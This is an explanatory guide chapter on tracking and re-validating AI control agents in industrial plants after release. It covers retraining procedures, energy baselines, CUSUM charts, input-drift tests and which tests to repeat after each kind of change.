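Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system may keep learning without a new assessment if the supplier defined the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. For a plant, this could mean approving a retraining procedure in which the agent learns on a separate computer and the version in service stays frozen until a new version passes a fixed set of tests. Such a procedure is compatible with CISA's guidance, which recommends updating models regularly and validating them in simulation before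 deployment.

The more often the agent retrains, the more often a faulty policy is likely to enter service. Suppose one retraining in 50 produces a faulty policy, however often the agent retrains, and the tests catch nine faulty policies out of ten. A faulty policy then enters service about every 16 months with daily retraining, or about once in 42 years with monthly retraining. The team also needs evidence for the catch rate, which it can get by planting faulty policies among good ones and running the tests. Catching 29 out of 29 supports a rate of at least 90%.

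On present evidence, approving such a procedure is reasonable if independent protection covers every serious hazard and a faulty version would mainly waste energy until someone noticed. The Google and Trane tests ran under roughly those conditions. The case for frozen versions is much stronger where the agent's output is the last check on safety or product quality, because even one faulty update could cause harm before anyone detects it. If an agent updates itself in service without passing any test, a manager has no version to approve. How much testing each update needs depends on what has changed.

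## Tracking performance and re-validating after changes

A release decision relies on tests of one policy in one plant under the conditions of the test period, and all three can change afterwards. Chillers foul, tenants move out, technicians recalibrate sensors, and suppliers update their software. CISA lists model drift among the risks of AI in plants and notes that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. Tracking uses live data to check whether the agent still meets its release criteria.

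An agent's performance can change while it still meets those criteria. Suppose the campus approved its agent on condition that it saved at least 3%, and the A/B test showed a saving of 10%. If the saving falls to 6%, someone should find out why, but the agent can stay in control. At 2%, the approval no longer holds, and control should return to the old rules.

### What to measure

| Group | Measure for the chiller agent | Illustrative trigger for a review |
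|---|---|---|
| Results against the baseline | Electricity as a share of what the old rules would have used | An alarm on the chart described below |
| Limit violations and near misses | Minutes above 45 °F; episodes above 44 °F | Any breach beyond the permitted ones; seven near misses in a month |
| Fallback and overrides | Hours under the old rules; the cause of each handover | Two fallbacks in a week, or one without a known cause |
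| Distance from tested conditions | Hours in combinations of load and weather with little test data | More than 5% of the month |

Near misses are useful because real breaches are too rare to show a trend. If the plant normally has two near misses a month and they occur independently, the chance of seven or more in one month is below 0.5%.

The team should read the measures together. Energy results can improve just because the agent hands back control on more of the hot afternoons, which would show in the fallback record. Fewer overrides may mean that the agent has improved or that operators have stopped watching it. The fallback record also helps find faulty data. Luo and colleagues found some data faults only by watching performance closely or by noticing that the agent had lost control of the plant. Their software filled short gaps in a sensor's data with earlier readings. It makes sense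 to count these filled readings too, because a rising count can be a sign of a failing sensor.

Any measure of how far the agent is operating from its tested conditions has to account for combinations of conditions. The campus may have tested the agent at a load of 800 tons and at an outdoor temperature of 50 °F, but never at both together. Engineers can divide load and weather into bands and count the hours the agent runs in each combination that the tests barely covered.

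CISA also recommends regularly reviewing the results with operators and suppliers, and keeping a backup of a known good state that the plant can restore.

### Keeping a baseline

During the A/B test, the old rules ran the plant on about half of the days. After release they may never run it, so the team has to compare this year's agent with last year's baseline. Suppose fouling raises the plant's electricity use by 5% under either controller. An agent that saves 10% compared with the old rules then appears to save only 5.5% against last year's figures. Cleaning the chillers has the opposite effect and makes the agent's savings look larger than they are.

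| Remedy | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled baseline days | The old rules run the plant on one randomly chosen day in ten | Measures the present plant | Slow; gives up about a tenth of the saving |
| Control group | Some similar machines stay under the old rules | Gives a continuous comparison in the same weather | Needs many separate machines |
| Fitted model | A model predicts what the old rules would have used each day | Gives a result every day | Becomes outdated as the plant changes |

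If one day in ten is a baseline day, there are about 36 baseline days a year. If daily electricity use varies by 4% after adjustment for weather, the estimated saving has a 95% interval of ±1.4 percentage points over a year and ±2.8 over a quarter. A quarterly estimate of 8% would therefore be consistent with a true saving that is still 10%.

A company with 20 similar compressors could leave four under the old rules and compare how each group's electricity use changes. If the agent's 16 machines used on average 3% more electricity than the other four before release and 6% less afterwards, the agent probably accounts for the change of about nine percentage points. Technicians may look after the agent's machines better, so the company should choose the four at random and change them from time to time.

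A fitted model can fail suddenly. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, used data from a university building to predict its heating energy. When colder weather in October made the air-handling unit switch from one heating coil to another, a model fitted before the switch kept predicting the old pattern. A model retrained on the latest week's data soon recovered.

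Retraining a baseline model on new data doesn't work after release, because those data come from operation under the agent. The model would gradually come to predict operation with the agent instead of without it, and the measured saving would shrink towards zero however good the agent was.

A faulty input can also distort the comparison. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines control charts that use a second, correlated quantity to adjust the one of interest. A fairly small shift in the second quantity alone caused many more false alarms, especially when the correlation was strong. On the campus, an outdoor sensor now in direct sun would raise the model's estimate of electricity use under the old rules, so the agent's saving would look larger than it is, which could hide a real loss.

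The team can use the fitted model for daily tracking and the baseline days to correct it. If the model's predictions are 3% too high on the latest baseline days, the team lowers its predictions by 3%. The team can also run the old rules in shadow mode with little extra effort. Comparing the two controllers' decisions can show that the agent has started to behave differently, but not how much energy it saves.

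### Detecting a slow loss with a CUSUM chart

A loss of a few percentage points is about the size of the ordinary variation between days, so a limit on single days could miss it for weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses until chance is an unlikely explanation. If *xᵢ* is the electricity used on day *i* as a percentage of the baseline, μ₀ the expected percentage and σ its daily standard deviation, then

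zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ₀) / σ

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when Cᵢ exceeds the threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the team wants to detect, which gives the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm rate.

Suppose the agent should use 90% of the baseline's electricity, the daily standard deviation is 4 points, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5. In percentage points, the team subtracts 92 from each day's figure, adds the result to the running sum, resets any negative sum to zero, and investigates when the sum passes 20. If average use rises to 94%, the sum grows by two points a day and takes about ten days to reach 20. Here is one possible run after such a rise:

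| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (% of baseline) | 97 | 91 | 95 | 99 | 90 | 96 | 94 | 98 |
| Above or below 92 | +5 | −1 | +3 | +7 | −2 | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| Running sum | 5 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 18 | **24** |

No single day would trigger an alarm under a common limit of three standard deviations, which allows up to 102%. Dividing the sum by the number of days since it was last zero, then adding 92, gives an estimate of the new level, here 24/8 + 92, or 95%.

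The next table shows the average number of days before an alarm. The figures come from an online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and from the statistics software company JMP.

| True electricity use | CUSUM chart | Limit of three standard deviations on single days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 465 | 370 |
| 91% | 139 | 281 |
| 92% | 38 | 155 |
| 93% | 17 | 82 |
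| 94% | 10 | 44 |
| 102% | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM chart is much faster for small losses and slightly slower for very large ones, so many teams run both charts. The 465 days between false alarms apply to a two-sided chart, which keeps a second sum for falls. Falls matter because a sudden drop in electricity use may come from a broken meter. A team that watches only for rises would get a false alarm about every 930 days.

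These are averages. Even with 465 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 54%.

The expected 90% is an estimate from the A/B test. If the true figure was 91% all along, the chart will raise an alarm after 139 days on average, even though nothing has changed since release. The alarm is still useful because it shows that the original estimate was too optimistic.

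After a repair or retraining, the team can start the sum at half the threshold instead of zero. With this head start, the chart detects a rise to 94% in an average of 6.4 days instead of 10.4, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 days. According to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, the international standard for these charts covers both the head start and rules for analysing old records.

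### When days are not independent

The run lengths above assume that daily errors are independent and normally distributed, with a known standard deviation. But errors on neighbouring days are often correlated, as they are in an A/B test. A correlation of 0.5 would cause a false alarm about once a month, by a rough calculation. In *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021) advise modelling such correlation to protect against extra false alarms.

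*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that monitors temperatures, where standard control charts would have stopped production far more often than the existing rules did, and more often than the factory could accept. The charts used 30 averages an hour, so even with independent data they would have given a false alarm about every 12 hours. Charting one figure a day avoids most of these false alarms.

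One of two common remedies for the remaining correlation is pre-whitening, which predicts each day's value from the previous day's and charts the prediction errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) cites a proof that a shift in the original data always appears in the errors at the same time. However, the shift is smaller in the errors, so with a correlation of 0.5, detecting the rise to 94% would take about four weeks instead of ten days.

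The other remedy is to set the threshold by simulation. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a block bootstrap, which joins random blocks of consecutive past observations into many artificial histories, preserving the correlation within each block. The team runs the chart on these histories and adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as it wants. The records must come from a period when the agent was working properly, or the threshold will be too high.

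An error in the standard deviation also changes how often false alarms occur. If the true value is 4 points but the team estimates 3.6 from a short record, false alarms come about every 195 days instead of every 465.

CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, and it advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a plant has ten such charts and a real loss occurs once in three years. The charts would produce nearly eight false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 25 would be real. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, so it is better to chart a few important results and review the other measures monthly.

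### Tests for changes in the inputs

An input-drift test compares recent readings with those from the validation period, without looking at the agent's results. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S would require a description of all common and rare variations in a model's inputs, which could serve as the reference. One widely used test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

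D = max over *x* of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The test raises many alarms that don't matter. A month of five-minute readings contains 8,640 values, and with two samples of that size, a gap of about 0.02 is significant. If outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 10 °F, a half-degree change in its average is enough to trigger an alarm. Normal seasonal changes also trigger alarms, and the policy may hardly use the input that changed.

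More seriously, the test can miss changes that matter. Fouling makes a chiller use more electricity at the same load and in the same weather, without changing the distribution of either. A control loop can also hide a faulty sensor. If the supply sensor starts to read 2 °F low, the loop warms the water until the reading returns to its 42 °F setpoint, so the log still shows 42 °F when the water is at 44 °F.

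Two other checks cover some of these gaps. Engineers can compare sensors that should agree, as the Google and Trane team did for a chiller and its supply pipe. They can also track the errors of a model that predicts the next readings from the current ones and the agent's actions. Fouling changes how the plant responds, so these errors grow even when each input looks normal.

Input tests are more valuable when predictions can't be checked until much later. A maintenance agent may predict that a bearing will fail in three months, and the plant can't check the prediction until then. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, Annex 22 would require a documented input range and ongoing performance monitoring for maintenance models that directly affect product quality. CISA gives the example of charting a maintenance system's predicted downtime to find outliers. An outlier may be a correct warning,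 so an engineer should inspect the machine before concluding that the model is wrong.

For a language-model agent, the team can run a fixed set of tasks every week. Suppose the set has 50 tasks, the agent normally succeeds on 95% of them, with failures spread evenly, and the team investigates after seven or more failures. A false alarm occurs in about 1% of weeks. If the success rate drops to 85%, each weekly run has a 64% chance of triggering an investigation.

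### What each change requires

QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* explains that the draft would make drug manufacturers assess every change to the model, the system, the process, the input data or the environment, and retest by default. The same rule suits other plants, but it only works if the team knows about the change. A technician who recalibrates a sensor may not know that an agent uses it. The plant can mark every sensor, machine and control program that the agent depends on, so that a work order on any of them notifies the engineer in charge.

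| Change | What can go wrong | Tests to repeat, besides regression tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor recalibration | The policy has adapted to the old error | Replay of records with corrected readings; limit checks; a few closely watched days |
| Equipment cleaning | The agent underrates the machine; the baseline is outdated | Action sensitivity tests; new baseline days; a new CUSUM reference |
| Equipment replacement | The new machine responds differently | Hazard analysis; simulation with a refitted twin; fallback rehearsals; limited closed loop |
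| New product | Conditions fall outside the operating range | Hazard analysis; new limits; repeated trials with the product |
| Retraining | The new policy has new faults | Simulation, records and shadow mode; staged handover if behaviour differs much |
| Changed prompt or tool | The agent calls tools wrongly or gains permissions | All sandbox tasks, several times each; every forbidden action |
| Supplier's model update | Any behaviour may change | The same tests, plus hostile inputs and a comparison of the old and new versions |

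Regression tests repeat the situations in which the agent once failed. The team should add a test for each fallback, dangerous recommendation or wrong diagnosis, including the inputs needed to reproduce it. When the agent's behaviour is partly random, each test needs several runs. If the agent still fails a scenario 20% of the time, 14 runs have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. Passing these tests shows only that the known failures haven't returned, so the team also needs to test new scenarios.

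Recalibration is the easiest change to underestimate because it makes the data more accurate. Before the technician starts recalibrating, engineers can add the expected correction to recorded readings and check how the agent's decisions change. If they can't do this in time, the plant should run on the old rules until the check is done.

Cleaning a chiller can hide a later fault in the agent. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose capacity and performance over months to years, and that efficiency rises immediately after a cleaning. If a cleaning lowers the campus's electricity use from 90% to 85% of an outdated baseline, and the agent later develops a fault that adds five points, the figure returns to 90% and the chart raises no alarm. The team therefore has to re-measure the baseline after each cleaning.

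A controller that isn't retrained can lose most of its benefit as the weather changes. Over 31 weeks of simulation, Naug and colleagues compared a controller retrained every week with a fixed one. The retrained controller saved 301 kBTU (about 88 kWh) a week compared with the building's rules, while the fixed one saved 30 kBTU. The fixed controller had last trained in warmer weather. It saved slightly more cooling energy than the retrained one, but used 161 kBTU a week more for heating than the rules did, so tracking only cooling would have missed the problem. The comparison used models fitted to the building's data, so the size of the difference in a real building is uncertain.

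Retraining has its own risks, as the hotel controller's faulty nightly training showed. Zhang and colleagues test candidate policies in a digital twin that they keep updating with plant data, and experts check the results before a policy goes into use. When the twin changes, the team should also rerun the current policy in it. Otherwise, a new policy may score better only because it ran in a newer version of the twin.

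When a supplier issues an update, the plant should keep the old version available until the new one has passed. Running both on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 100 tasks the new version fails eight that the old one passed, and passes three that the old one failed. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.23). The plant should still examine each of the eight new failures, because one may involve a dangerous action.

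### Failures after release

Public accounts of named industrial control agents that got worse after release are hard to find. Companies publicise successes, such as the years of operation without model-related problems at ENEOS, but have little reason to report switching an agent off. The shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

In the clearest case from 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter in April to a drug manufacturer that had used AI agents to write the specifications, procedures and master production or control records that govern production. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the company's quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents, and that the FDA addressed the matter in its own subsection of the letter. Another vendor, IntuitionLabs, says the letter appears to be the first of its kind to cite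 "overreliance on artificial intelligence".

The letter also covered much wider manufacturing failures, so the agents were only part of the problem. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents got worse over time. Their documents may have been equally poor from the first day, and checking them could have revealed this. If 10% of the documents were faulty, a random sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one faulty document.

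The anonymous drug maker's AI tool, which never graded an incident at the packaging site as high risk, is a better example of a failure that tracking should catch. If 5% of those incidents should have been graded high risk, a tool that graded correctly would have had less than a 5% chance of giving 60 lower grades in a row.

Zhang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of data-centre operators who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to growing awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to explain. The surveys measure opinion and don't give a failure rate. A buyer who wants better evidence can ask a supplier how many customers have switched its agent off after release, and ask those customers why.
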